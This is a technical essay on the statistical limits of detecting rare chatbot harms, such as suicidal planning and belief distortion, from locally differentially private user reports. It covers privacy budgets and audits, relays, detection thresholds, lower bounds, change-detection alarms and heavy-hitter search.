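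Since the first audit, Apple has published its ε and daily limits for most of these features. If each limit applies to each feature separately, they add up to ε = 38 a day, more than twice the 16 that Tang and colleagues criticized. Apple keeps the data for up to 18 months. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes the system behind a later feature that chooses cover photos. The system combines reports from groups of 150,000 before analysis, and two server components independently add more noise. For its emoji generator, Apple describes the effect of the noise but doesn't give an ε. Since iOS 27, Apple has been asking users to opt in to AI training on their data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026). An audit of noisy reports wouldn't cover data that users share that way.

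### What the noise doesn't cover

The guarantee applies to the randomized answer. A report can give its sender away in other ways:

- The network address. A report normally arrives with an IP address, which lets the developer link a user's reports and often identify the household.
- Timing. If a device sends its report a minute after a conversation ends, a cloud provider can match the two. The device should choose the sending time without regard to what the user does.
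- The fact of reporting. On macOS 10.12, the software stored a record only for words that the user had never typed before. Somebody with access to the computer could type an unusual word and watch the database to find out whether the owner had ever used it.
- Labels attached to the answer. The macOS records showed which feature and which language a user was using. If reports from a million users carry one of 50 languages, 20 device models and 5 app versions, there are 5,000 combinations with an average of 200 users each, and some will have only one.
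- Visible changes in memoized answers, which can show when a crisis began even if each answer is noisy.
- Correlated traits. Suppose a developer asks about suicidal intent, sleeplessness and heavy drinking in three separate reports, each at ε = 1. If true cases tend to have all three and other users have none, three yeses multiply the odds by up to e³, and the probability rises from 0.15% to 2.9%. All three questions should draw on the same privacy budget.

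Noise also cannot prevent conclusions about a user that would hold even if the user had never taken part. If the totals show that a harm is common among people who use a certain app late at night, anyone who knows that a friend does so can infer that the friend may be affected.

### Sending reports through a relay

A relay can hide the network address without requiring users to trust the developer to delete it. The internet standard by Thomson and Wood, in *Oblivious HTTP*, lists usage reports as one of its applications. It works like this:

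1. The device encrypts its report with the developer's public key.
2. It sends the encrypted report to a relay, which a different organization must run.
3. The relay forwards the report without the device's address.
4. The developer's server decrypts the report.

The relay can identify who sent a report but can't read it, and the developer reads the report without learning who sent it. Mozilla has used a relay run by the network company Fastly to collect Firefox performance data since 2023, according to an encyclopedia article also titled *Oblivious HTTP*. Odoh proposes using such a relay instead of the Apple server that strips addresses, because outsiders can hardly check whether that server deletes them.

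In the example with daily flags at ε = 4, a relay makes the reports reveal much less about a person, because the developer doesn't know who sent a given "yes" or what that person sent yesterday. On an average day, about 300 of the million users have a bad day and about 18,300 people send a "yes", so a given "yes" has a 1.6% chance of being true. The estimated total is as accurate as without the relay, because debiasing only needs the number of yeses.

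However, the relay has to be trusted not to share its records with the developer, because together the two can put names back on the reports. A court could also order both to cooperate. Gadotti and colleagues make the same point about services that shuffle reports before passing them on.

Even an honest relay can't remove identifying information inside the encrypted report, such as an account number, a rare combination of labels, or the permanent hashing rule that each device keeps under LOLOHA. A dishonest developer could also give every device a different encryption key and recognize each device by its key, so devices need a way to check that they all get the same key.

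Thomson and Wood also warn about traffic analysis, in which someone watching the network on both sides of the relay matches messages by their timing and size. The relay can delay messages and forward them in large batches, and devices can pad their reports to a standard length. A daily harm report can wait a few hours, unlike a web page that someone is trying to load.

Anonymity also makes cheating easier, because the developer can no longer tell whether 10,000 yeses came from 10,000 devices or from one. The relay can still count the messages from each address, so it has to limit them.

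### An audit checklist

An auditor should be able to answer six questions about any such system. The examples use the schedule where each user reports on one random day out of 30, at ε = 1.

1. What is the unit? One ε may cover a message, a day's answer or everything a user sends, and somebody with two devices may get two budgets. In the example, the unit is one device's answer for one day.
2. What period does the guarantee cover? The example protects any 30 consecutive days if the schedule is fixed. A promise "per report" covers no period at all.
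3. What is the total ε over that period, across all features? The auditor should add up every report that a device may send, including reports on related questions, then work out what the total means for a user who starts at 0.15% and for one who starts at 10%. The example has a total of 1 per month and about 12 per year.
4. How does the budget reset? It should not carry over, and an update should not be able to raise it without notice. A lifetime limit is better still, although it means that devices eventually stop reporting.
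5. Which code is actually running on the device? The auditor should compare the installed software with the published code and test the randomizer directly. If it receives a true "yes" 100,000 times at ε = 1, with memoization switched off, it should return about 26,900 noes, give or take 140. A predictable random number generator would pass this test, so somebody also has to read the code. If the randomizer runs on a server, outsiders need another way to check it, such as a trusted execution environment.
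6. What can an attacker learn in practice? The auditor should simulate users with realistic habits, give an attacker everything that the developer receives, including arrival times and labels, and count the correct guesses. If an attack flags a share a of true cases and a share b of other users, the definition implies that the real ε is at least ln(a/b). The attack on daily flags at ε = 4 caught 93% of true cases and 0.0014% of other users, so those reports had a monthly ε of at least 11, whatever the documentation promised. A failed attack proves much less, because somebody else can try a better one on the same stored reports.

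## How rare a harm can be before the noise hides it

An audit can confirm that a system provides its stated ε, but the developer still has to work out which harms monitoring can detect at that ε.

### Five standard errors

Even if no user shows the harm, the noise pushes the estimated prevalence above or below zero, with a standard error of 1/(2 sinh(ε/2)√n) for n users. A sensible rule is to raise the alarm only when the estimate is more than three standard errors above zero. Noise alone then causes a false alarm in about one of every 740 surveys.

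A harm whose true prevalence is exactly three standard errors would still escape half the time, because its estimate is as likely to fall below the line as above it. If the true prevalence is five standard errors, the developer misses the harm only when the noise pushes the estimate down by more than two, which happens about once in 44 surveys. So

detection limit = 5 / (2 sinh(ε/2) √n),

which is about 4.8/√n at ε = 1. Here is the limit for different numbers of users:

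| Users | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.99% | 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.069% | 0.0092% |
| 10 million | 0.31% | 0.15% | 0.067% | 0.022% | 0.0029% |
| 100 million | 0.099% | 0.048% | 0.021% | 0.0069% | 0.00092% |
| 1 billion | 0.031% | 0.015% | 0.0067% | 0.0022% | 0.00029% |

*Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, which puts it in the bottom row. At that size, the limit is about 1 in 46,000 at ε = 4 and 3 in a million at ε = 8. But ε = 8 produces too few false answers to hide the true cases, so the developer gets that sensitivity by giving up most of the privacy.

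Adding users only slowly reduces the smallest share of them that a harm can affect and still be reliably detected. To find a harm that affects one person in a million at ε = 1, the developer would need about 2 × 10^13 users, well over 2,000 times as many people as are alive. The number of people a harm must affect before the developer can count on detecting it also rises with the population, from about 4,800 in a population of a million to about 152,000 in a population of a billion.

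A developer who accepts more mistakes can halve these limits. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the limit is two and a half standard errors. But a weekly survey would then produce two or three false alarms a year for each harm on the list.

The table assumes that every user sends one report and that the classifier makes no mistakes. If each user reports on only one day in 30, the limits for daily figures are 5.5 times higher. For a billion users at ε = 1, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate is two-thirds of the limit. At ε = 4, the same error is more than four times the limit, so it hides more harm than the noise does.

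If a trusted party adds the noise centrally at ε = 1, five standard errors are about seven people, whether the population is a million or a billion. (Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does, so it takes about nine people to keep exactly the same error rates.)

### Why a better rule doesn't remove the √n

For a yes-or-no harm, no randomizer can do better than a biased coin, and the argument for this is short.

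For each possible report under a rule that satisfies ε-local differential privacy, let r be the probability that a true case sends it divided by the probability that an unaffected user does. The definition requires r to be between e^−ε and e^ε. The average of r over unaffected users' reports is exactly 1, because the probabilities that a true case sends each possible report add up to 1.

Let r be how many times as likely a given report is to come from a true case as from an unaffected user. If a share θ of users are true cases, each report is 1 + θ(r − 1) times as likely as it would be with no cases. These shifts are the developer's only evidence of the harm. When θ is small, n independent reports can put the harm at most θ√(nV) standard errors from zero, where V is the variance of r among unaffected users. Local differential privacy keeps r between e^−ε and e^ε, and r averages 1 among unaffected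 users, so V is at most (e^ε − 1)(1 − e^−ε), which equals (2 sinh(ε/2))². The greatest possible distance from zero is therefore θ√n × 2 sinh(ε/2) standard errors, which randomized response achieves.

This argument covers a single round of reports, but a server could also ask follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) proves that any local protocol for counting yeses in ℓ rounds still has an error of at least about √n/ℓ, ignoring constants and logarithms. The central problem in the proof is very close to harm monitoring. The server has to distinguish a population with no yeses from one where a small random fraction answer yes, and it fails with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows. Chan, Shi and Song (2012), in *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation*, studied the same kind of problem, in which many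 parties each hold one part of a total.

Dividing by ℓ leaves open whether thousands of rounds would help. In *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, Duchi and Rogers (2019) prove bounds that hold for every ε, however much the server and the users interact. When each user has a list of d numbers and the server estimates the average list, the best guarantee on the mean squared error is about d²/(n × min(ε, ε²)). With one number and a small ε, the typical error is therefore about 1/(ε√n), as with the coin.

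*Local, Private, Efficient Protocols for Succinct Histograms* (Smith and Bassily, 2015) gives the relevant result for lists of possible harms. It builds on a method by Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright for carrying lower bounds from ordinary statistics over to the local model. The paper shows that when ε is small, a noisy report carries at most about ε² of information about the true answer. Halving ε therefore leaves a quarter of the information per report, so the developer needs four times as many users to compensate.

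In Smith and Bassily's hardest case, one item out of d is more frequent than the rest, nobody knows which, and all other answers are random. Every local protocol has a worst-case error of at least about √(log d / (ε²n)), however much computing power the server has. The logarithm grows slowly, so going from a list of 100 harms to one of 10,000 raises this minimum by only 41%. A central method can find the item with an error that doesn't depend on the length of the list. Smith and Bassily also found that a looser guarantee, one that may fail with a small probability δ, doesn't help unless δ is so large that the guarantee means little.

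Any method that makes false alarms much rarer must also raise the detection limit somewhat. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) proves that to keep the probability of an estimated count missing by more than its stated error at or below β, the stated error must be at least about √(n log(1/β))/ε.

*Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) reaches the √n from another direction. If someone strips the names from n noisy reports and shuffles them, the batch as a whole satisfies central differential privacy, with an ε that is smaller by a factor of about √n. So if a local method could avoid the √n penalty, shuffling its reports would give a central method more accurate than any central method can be. (This works for the kinds of local method that the shuffling theorem covers.)

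All of these results assume that the devices share no secrets that the server can't see. Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost*. In the simplest version, two phones agree on a secret random number, and one adds it to its answer while the other subtracts it. Each report looks random, but the number cancels out in the total. Pathegama and colleagues construct noise for any number of users that cancels almost completely and still satisfies the strict ε definition. The remaining error is as small as with central noise and doesn't grow with n. Each user's protection holds even if the server learns everyone else's data and noise.

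So the √n penalty comes from using independent noise for each user, not from adding the noise on the device. But the construction isn't ready for a billion phones. The paper tests it numerically with only two users and leaves open how devices would generate the shared randomness efficiently and securely. The noise also has to cancel across all users, so one phone that loses its connection before reporting could ruin the total.

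### Published harm rates against the limit

The most direct test of the detection limit is to compare it with the rates of harms that developers have already measured. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

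Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured a different set of harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They ran the conversations through Clio and had a Claude model rate each relevant one for its potential to distort what the user believes, values or does. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that the model had confirmed, and others later regretted sending messages it had drafted.

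The table gives the number of reports a developer would need to detect each harm. For the rates per conversation, each user would report on one randomly chosen conversation.

| Harm | Rate | Reports needed at ε = 1 | At ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User severely vulnerable (Sharma and colleagues) | 1 in 300 conversations | 2.1 million | 43,000 |
| Suicidal planning, or emotional attachment (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 10 million | 210,000 |
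| Severe potential to distort beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% of conversations | 40 million | 820,000 |
| Psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% of weekly users | 47 million | 970,000 |
| Signs that beliefs were distorted (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.048% of conversations | 100 million | 2.1 million |
| Signs that actions were distorted (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.018% of conversations | 710 million | 15 million |

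A service the size of ChatGPT could detect every harm in this table at ε = 1, if all its users took part. A service with 10 million users could barely detect suicidal planning, and one with a million could detect none of the harms.

The number of reports needed depends heavily on whether each one covers a user's whole week or a single message. OpenAI found signs of emotional attachment in 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages. If each user reported on one random message instead of the whole week, the developer would need about 260 million reports instead of 10 million.

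The cost of the noise is clearest next to what Sharma and colleagues achieved without it. From 1.5 million conversations, they put the rate of distorted beliefs at 0.048%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The same number of reports at ε = 1 would give a standard error of 0.078 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. (Their interval leaves out mistakes by the classifier. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but a difference of one level can decide whether a conversation counts as severe.)

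Detecting a harm is also easier than tracking changes in it, because the difference between two surveys has a standard error about 1.4 times that of one survey. With a billion users and ε = 1 for each survey, the developer can reliably notice a change of about 0.021 percentage points or more. A rise in suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18% would be large enough, but a rise in psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.09% would be slightly too small.

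OpenAI's three rates describe the state users are in, but a developer may care more about how often its model makes things worse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports finding no public source with complete data on the number of conversations a year in which chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who seek support.

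Such failures must be rarer than the conversations in which they occur. Suppose that ChatGPT responds badly to one in ten of the users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. (OpenAI hasn't published this figure, and warns that the error rates in its deliberately difficult tests don't represent ordinary use.) The failures would then affect 0.015% of users, which is at the detection limit for a billion users at ε = 1. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and improved model had reduced undesirable responses in this area by 65%. A reduction of that size would lower the share to about 0.005%, and the developer couldn't reliably tell from the noisy reports whether the fix had worked. If the model failed only one such user in a hundred, detecting the failures would require about 100 billion users.

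### Countries, age groups and model versions

Developers usually need to know where a harm is concentrated as well as its worldwide figure. Splitting the users into m equal groups multiplies the detection limit in each group by √m.

With a billion users at ε = 1, suicidal planning, which affects 0.15% of users, stays visible when the users are divided into up to 98 equal groups. Psychosis or mania, at 0.07%, stays visible in up to 21 groups, and a harm at 0.018% is visible only in the undivided total. A dashboard that divides users by 50 countries, six age bands and four model versions has 1,200 groups of about 830,000 users. In each group, about 1,250 people would show signs of suicidal planning, but about 4,400 would have to show them for the developer to notice.

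Common behavior is much easier to detect when the data is split into smaller groups. OpenAI found that less than 2% of teenagers chat with ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If the true figure were close to 2%, about 58,000 teenagers would be enough to detect it at ε = 1. However, long sessions are only a possible warning sign, and the harms that worry people most are far rarer.

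Breaking reports down by model version works poorly during a cautious launch, because few people have the new model. Suppose the developer first gives it to 1% of its billion users to catch problems early. The detection limit for those 10 million people is 0.15%, and comparing them with everyone else adds almost no further error. The rate of suicidal planning would therefore have to double, from 0.15% to 0.30%, before the developer could reliably detect the increase. With a larger test group, the developer could detect a smaller rise, but more people would be exposed to the faulty model.

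Slicing can help if the harm is concentrated enough. If a group contains a share s of all users and a share c of all true cases, looking at that group alone improves detection whenever c is greater than √s. A group with 4% of users, for example, has to contain more than 20% of the cases. Sharma and colleagues found some such concentration. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

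But the server has to know which group each report belongs to. That is fairly harmless to reveal if the group is a country, but not if it is the topic of a conversation or, in some cases, the user's age. If the software randomizes the group label together with the harm, each group's estimate includes noise from all the users instead of only its own. For a million users in ten equal groups at ε = 1, the detection limit within a group is 1.5% if the labels are revealed and 9.6% if they are hidden.

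### AlignDP's separate treatment of rare events

AlignDP, Gaikwad's proposed scheme for reports from language models, seems to avoid the detection limit. It adds noise to common values and handles rare ones separately. Gaikwad claims that the rare values get "effective zero-ε" local privacy, which would be the strongest protection possible.

At ε = 0, the probability of each report must be the same whatever the user's true value is. Under AlignDP, a user with a rare value sends that value unchanged, and users with other values never send it. The ratio in the definition of local differential privacy is therefore infinite, and so is ε. The format of a report also reveals whether the user's value is rare, because AlignDP sends common values as rows of bits and rare ones as plain symbols.

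Gaikwad bases the claim on a theorem. For an event with frequency μ and a rarity threshold α, the theorem bounds the chance of distinguishing the event from other rare events by exp(−2n(α − μ)²). The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which here limits how often a rare event will look common in a sample of n users. It doesn't limit what someone learns about a person from a report that contains the event. The bound also shrinks as n grows, although an aggregator learns more about the event from more reports.

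The experiment used 1,000 simulated users and 20 categories. Four categories were rare, at 0.25% each, and the threshold was 1%. With these numbers, the theorem limits the chance of distinguishing a rare event to 89%, which is a weak bound.

Gaikwad also simulated an attacker who could send up to 100 queries. The attacker's average error on the rare categories was about 0.001, compared with 0.0025 for always guessing zero without using the data. Gaikwad takes the 0.001 as evidence that these categories stayed hidden, but a small error normally means a good estimate. For the common categories, the correlation between the attacker's ranking and the true one rose from 0.85 after ten queries to 0.99 after 50. That leaves the attacker very little to learn, though Gaikwad describes it as a ceiling.

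In the experiment, the aggregator protects rare events by never publishing a separate figure for each of them. Suicidal planning could therefore double from 0.15% to 0.30% of users without showing up in the published output.

The common categories have a problem too, because Gaikwad understates their ε. The paper gives it as log((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of flipping a bit. That formula is correct for a yes-or-no question, and with p = 0.25 it gives about 1.1, the same as in the coin-flip survey. But the paper describes a row with one bit per category. The rows for two categories differ in two bits, so if the software flips each bit with probability 0.25, ε is about 2.2.

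According to the paper's notes, the code actually uses K-ary randomized response. With 20 categories, it sends the true one about 75% of the time and each of the others about 1.3% of the time. A user in a given category is therefore 57 to 61 times as likely to report it as a user in another category, depending on whether the random replacement can be the true category. That makes ε about 4.0 to 4.1. If a user has a 0.15% chance of being in a sensitive category before the report, a report of that category raises the chance to about 8%, compared with 0.45% at the stated ε.

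The larger ε also explains why the scheme recovered the common categories so well. With 1,000 users and the code's settings, the standard error for a category is about 0.5 percentage points. At the stated ε of 1.1, it would be about 7 points, which is more than the average share of a common category (about 6%).

Gaikwad's debiasing formula also has a small error that would matter for rare harms. It divides the probability of a false answer among all 20 categories instead of the 19 false ones. If the software sends the true category with the probability used in the formula, an empty category gets an average estimate of 0.08%, which is more than OpenAI's figure for signs of psychosis or mania.

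### Protecting only the "yes"

A more careful design gives full protection to sensitive answers and less to harmless ones. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limit of Discrete Distribution Estimation under Utility-Optimized Local Differential Privacy*, use the example of asking people whether they have violated a policy, where only a "yes" is embarrassing. In a design by Mangat, people whose true answer is yes always say "yes", and people whose true answer is no sometimes say "yes" too, so that a "yes" doesn't prove a violation. Anyone who says "no" is telling the truth. The one-coin version of the survey trick works the same way.

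*Utility-Optimized Local Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Distribution Estimation* (2018) turned this into a general definition. The definition divides the possible reports into protected and invertible ones. A protected report must satisfy the usual e^ε limit for every pair of true values. An invertible report reveals the true value with certainty, but only users with harmless values may send one.

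For a harm flag at ε = 1, unaffected users would say "yes" 37% of the time. With a million users, this lowers the standard error from 960 people to 763 and the detection limit from 0.48% to 0.38%. At ε = 4, the improvement is less than 1%. Yoon and colleagues show that the smallest possible mean squared error under this definition still shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the detection limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

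Protecting only the "yes" answers brings a small gain, because nearly all the noise comes from users without the harm. Many of them must still answer "yes", or the true cases would stand out.

This saving also depends on treating "no" as harmless to reveal, which is doubtful for a harm flag. At ε = 1, the developer could rule out 63% of unaffected users with certainty after one report. An employer or insurer who obtained the reports could do the same, and everyone not yet ruled out would look more suspicious. If the software randomized a fresh answer every day, an unaffected user would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of going two weeks without reporting "no". Among a million users, 1,500 of them lasting cases, the only people who had not reported "no" by then would be those 1,500 and perhaps one other person.

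## Raising alarms and finding patterns nobody listed

The detection limit applies to a single estimate. A developer who gets a new estimate every day can combine the evidence from several days, so a rise too small to detect on one day may still set off an alarm within a week.

Suppose a harm normally affects 0.1% of 100 million users, and each user reports on one random day in 30 at ε = 1. About 3.3 million reports arrive each day, and the daily estimate has a standard error of 0.053 percentage points. If the harm doubles to 0.2% and stays there, the daily estimates average 1.9 standard errors above their old level. An alarm that goes off when one day's estimate is at least three standard errors above normal takes about seven days on average to catch the increase. When the rate hasn't changed, the alarm goes off by chance about once every 740 days.

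### A running sum

A faster alarm uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

1. The developer picks the rise worth catching, here from 0.1% to 0.2%, and notes the midpoint, 0.15%.
2. Every day, the server subtracts the midpoint from the debiased estimate and adds the difference to a running sum.
3. If the sum falls below zero, the server resets it to zero.
4. The server raises the alarm when the sum reaches 0.19 percentage points.

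While the harm stays at 0.1%, the sum loses 0.05 points a day on average and usually stays near zero. After the doubling, it gains 0.05 points a day on average, so it reaches 0.19 in about four days. If the first four estimates are 0.22%, 0.16%, 0.23% and 0.21%, the sum goes to 0.07, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.22, and the alarm goes off on the fourth day.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, call the average time until a false alarm the average run length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection with Local Differential Privacy*, apply CUSUM to locally private reports. They show that a threshold of log γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ, and that the average delay is then about

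log γ / (evidence per time step).

The evidence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the noisy reports look before and after the change. For daily estimates, it is half the square of the shift, measured in standard errors, or 1.9²/2 ≈ 1.8. With γ = 1,000 days, log γ is 6.9, and dividing by 1.8 gives a delay of 3.8 days. No other alarm is faster for a given randomizing rule and a large γ.

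Here is the delay in days for other choices, with the sum tuned to each rise:

| Harm rises from 0.1% to | One false alarm per 100 days | Per 1,000 days | Per 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.15% | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.12% | 64 | 95 | 127 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays the detection of a doubling by little more than a day. The size of the rise matters much more, because halving it quadruples the delay. By a standard approximation, the threshold of 0.19 points gives a false alarm about once in 5,000 days, which is rarer than guaranteed. The developer could lower the threshold to 0.15 points and still average about 1,000 days between false alarms. For the rise to 0.12%, this would cut the delay roughly in half.

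A four-day delay is good for a service this large, but it takes about 12.7 million noisy reports. Without noise, the same formula gives about 18,000 reports, which would arrive within minutes. In Xie and Zhang's version, a trusted party adds noise to the running sum and to the threshold. At ε = 1, this raises the threshold by about 39%, and the delay grows roughly in proportion. Local noise makes the delay about 700 times as long as it would be without noise.

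Zhang and colleagues randomize each yes-or-no bit by adding Laplace noise to it. In simulations with ε from 0.5 to 2, their alarm was consistently faster than one that truncated the raw value and added noise. This was a weak comparison, because the second alarm's analysis ignored the noise. For a yes-or-no harm, the developer should keep the coin flips, because at ε = 1 they provide about 27% more evidence per report than Laplace noise does. Switching to Laplace noise would lengthen the delay from 3.8 days to 4.8.

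### When the normal rate is unknown or drifts

The running sum requires the developer to know the normal rate. *Locally private online change point detection* (Berrett and Yu, 2021), the first paper on change detection with local privacy, gives a method without this requirement. Whenever new data arrives, the method compares the average before each possible change point with the average after it. It raises an alarm if any of these differences exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises slowly over time, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

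When the privacy parameter ε is small, the delay in detecting a change of size κ in an average is provably at most proportional to 1/(κ²ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. A proof also shows that no locally private method can do much better, even if each user's randomizing rule may depend on earlier reports. So halving ε makes the delay about four times as long, even with the best method.

Local privacy slows detection more when the developer is looking for a change in a relationship, such as how the rate of harm depends on session length. With a single feature like session length, a change half as large takes 16 times as long to detect with local privacy and 8 times as long without it. Adding features widens this gap. Berrett and Yu tested their method on 1,000 simulated streams at each of several values of ε from 1 to 6, and the false alarm rate stayed below their 10% target at every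 value.

Their guarantee requires a long enough stretch of data from before the change. If a new product harms people at a steady rate from the day it launches, there is no earlier rate to compare with, so a change alarm won't go off and the developer has to look at the level of harm instead.

A change in the classifier can also set off the alarm, because a running sum is very good at picking up small lasting shifts, whatever causes them. If the threshold is 0.15 points and the false positive rate rises unnoticed by 0.01 percentage points, false alarms come about every 340 days instead of every 1,000. A rise of 0.05 points sets off the alarm within about two weeks, although the harm hasn't changed.

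After an alarm, the developer will want to know when the rise began, to see whether it matches a release. *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* (Yadav, Cadir and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, using the example of a health office that dates a disease outbreak from hospital records. The method tries every possible starting date and picks the one that best explains the noisy reports. If the developer knows the rates before and after the doubling, the paper's bound implies a chance of about 5% or less that the estimated date is off by more than a week. A company that updates its model every few days may therefore be unable to tell which update caused the rise.

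### Watching thousands of categories

A developer with a list of 100 harms could run a separate sum for each. To keep false alarms as rare for the whole list as for one harm, each sum needs a threshold of log(100 × 1,000), or 11.5, instead of 6.9. With one bit per category, the noise in each estimate is also twice as large, which divides the evidence by four. Together, these changes increase the detection time from 3.8 days to about 25.

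The alternative is to combine all the sums into one. *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) does this for a trusted party that watches K streams without knowing which ones will change. Its guarantee gets weaker as K grows. Even with very little noise, guaranteeing an average run length of 1,000 requires a threshold of about 16 for one stream and 230 for a hundred. If only one of the hundred harms rises, the guaranteed delay is about 14 times as long as for a single stream. If all 100 rise equally, the evidence is 100 times as strong and the delay is much shorter. A combined sum is therefore better for detecting a bad update that makes many things slightly worse, while separate sums are better for detecting a single new problem.

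Long lists also raise the bar for a single survey. At three standard errors, a list of 10,000 harms that affect nobody produces about 13 false alarms every time. To bring this down to one false alarm in 740 surveys for the whole list, the developer has to move the line. With 100 million users who each send one report at ε = 1, the limits are:

| Categories | Alarm line, in standard errors | Smallest share reliably detected |
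|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.048% |
| 100 | 4.2 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 0.14% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.0 | 0.15% |

Going from one question to a hundred raises the detection limit considerably, mostly because the noise doubles. After that, the limit rises slowly. The bigger problem is that longer lists usually have narrower categories. A harm that affects 0.15% of users is just detectable as one category, even on a list of a million. If the developer splits it into five equally common variants, each affects 0.03% of users, which is below every limit in the table.

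A developer can recover some sensitivity by running a second survey the next month. It could ask only about the categories that scored above three standard errors in the first. For a list of 10,000, these would include about 13 false leads as well as any real harm, and the detection limit would fall from 0.14% to about 0.11%. The follow-up takes another month and adds ε = 1 to every user's privacy loss.

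### Searching for common phrases

Sometimes the developer has no list of patterns to look for. Suppose a dangerous online challenge with an eight-letter name starts to appear in conversations, and nobody at the company has heard of it. There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter strings, too many to estimate their frequencies one by one.

Private search for frequent items, also known as heavy hitters, builds up the string from its beginning. *Asymptotically Optimal Locally Private Heavy Hitters via Parameterized Sketches* (2021) gives the reason why this works: if an item is frequent, so is every prefix of it. In Wang, Li and Jha (2017), *Locally Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Identification*, the server divides the users into groups, and each group reports a prefix. With four groups, the search could go like this:

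1. Users in the first group send a noisy report of the first two letters. There are 676 possibilities.
2. The server keeps the most common ones, say 50, and drops the rest.
3. Users in the second group report the first four letters. The server checks only the 50 × 676 = 33,800 strings that begin with a surviving pair.
4. The third and fourth groups extend the survivors to six and then eight letters.

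*Practical Locally Private Heavy Hitters* (2017) searches a similar tree one bit at a time and prunes every branch that can't lead to a frequent item. Prefix search was still the usual approach in 2024, when *Federated Heavy Hitter Analytics with Local Differential Privacy* called the method of Wang, Li and Jha the state of the art.

Pruning makes the search feasible but limits it to common strings. With 100 million users and ε = 1, each of the four groups has 25 million people, and the standard error for one string is 0.038 percentage points. Allowing for 33,800 candidates, about 0.28% of users, or 280,000 people, would have to report the name for it to survive a step reliably. That is nearly twice the share of users who OpenAI estimates show explicit signs of suicidal planning, so the search would probably discard a word even if every user showing those signs typed exactly that word.

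Real users would not all type the same word. People describe the same distress in thousands of ways, and most of those sentences begin differently. Prefix search is much better at finding names, slang and copied prompts than at finding a kind of conversation.

Most of what it finds will also be harmless. In *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics* (2023), the server sends each device a deny list along with the surviving prefixes, and the device reports something not on the list. A developer could put common, harmless phrases on the list so that devices don't report them. This helps when a device would otherwise report a person's homework questions instead of a more worrying phrase, but it doesn't reduce the noise.

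Apple's search for popular emoji prompts can discover a term once hundreds of people use it, far fewer than 280,000. If Apple polled a million devices about a single term and relied on local noise alone, it could reliably detect 500 users of that term only at an ε of about 4.6 or more. So a low discovery threshold may just mean weaker protection for each person.

### Keeping a running top 20

*Local Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection in Data Streams with Bounded Memory* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding frequent items in a continuous stream. The server stores only the top K items, for example 20, and devices can see the current list. In the better versions of the method, a device first uses part of its ε to give a noisy answer to whether its item is on the list. If that answer is yes, it uses the rest to report which item it is, also with noise. If the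 answer is no, the device in one version usually reports only "other". Reports of unlisted items gradually reduce the smallest count on the list. When that count is near zero, devices report which unlisted items they have, still with noise, and one of those items replaces the one with the smallest count.

The team tested this with ε from 0.5 to 5 on artificial data and three real datasets: 0.9 million purchases from a Belgian shop, 8 million clicks on a Hungarian news site, and 300 million records from web documents with 5.26 million distinct items. At ε below 3, the two best versions beat K-ary randomized response on every dataset where the team could run both, finding more of the true top 20, ranking them better and estimating their counts more accurately. They also performed nearly as well as the same kind of tracker without privacy noise. For the web documents, the conventional methods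 needed more computing power or memory than the team's server had.

The method used about 3 kilobytes of memory on the click data, while the conventional methods used about 6,200. The paper emphasizes this 2,300-fold saving, but a company that runs AI models can easily spare 6 megabytes.

These tests are also much easier than finding a harm. In one artificial dataset, the top 20 items made up about 92% of the data, an average of 4.6% each. The team used 1% of the data to fill the list before the test began, so the tracker could start with many of the right answers. A new harm would be missing from any starting data. Accuracy fell when the starting data was less like the real stream, though it fell least for the two best versions.

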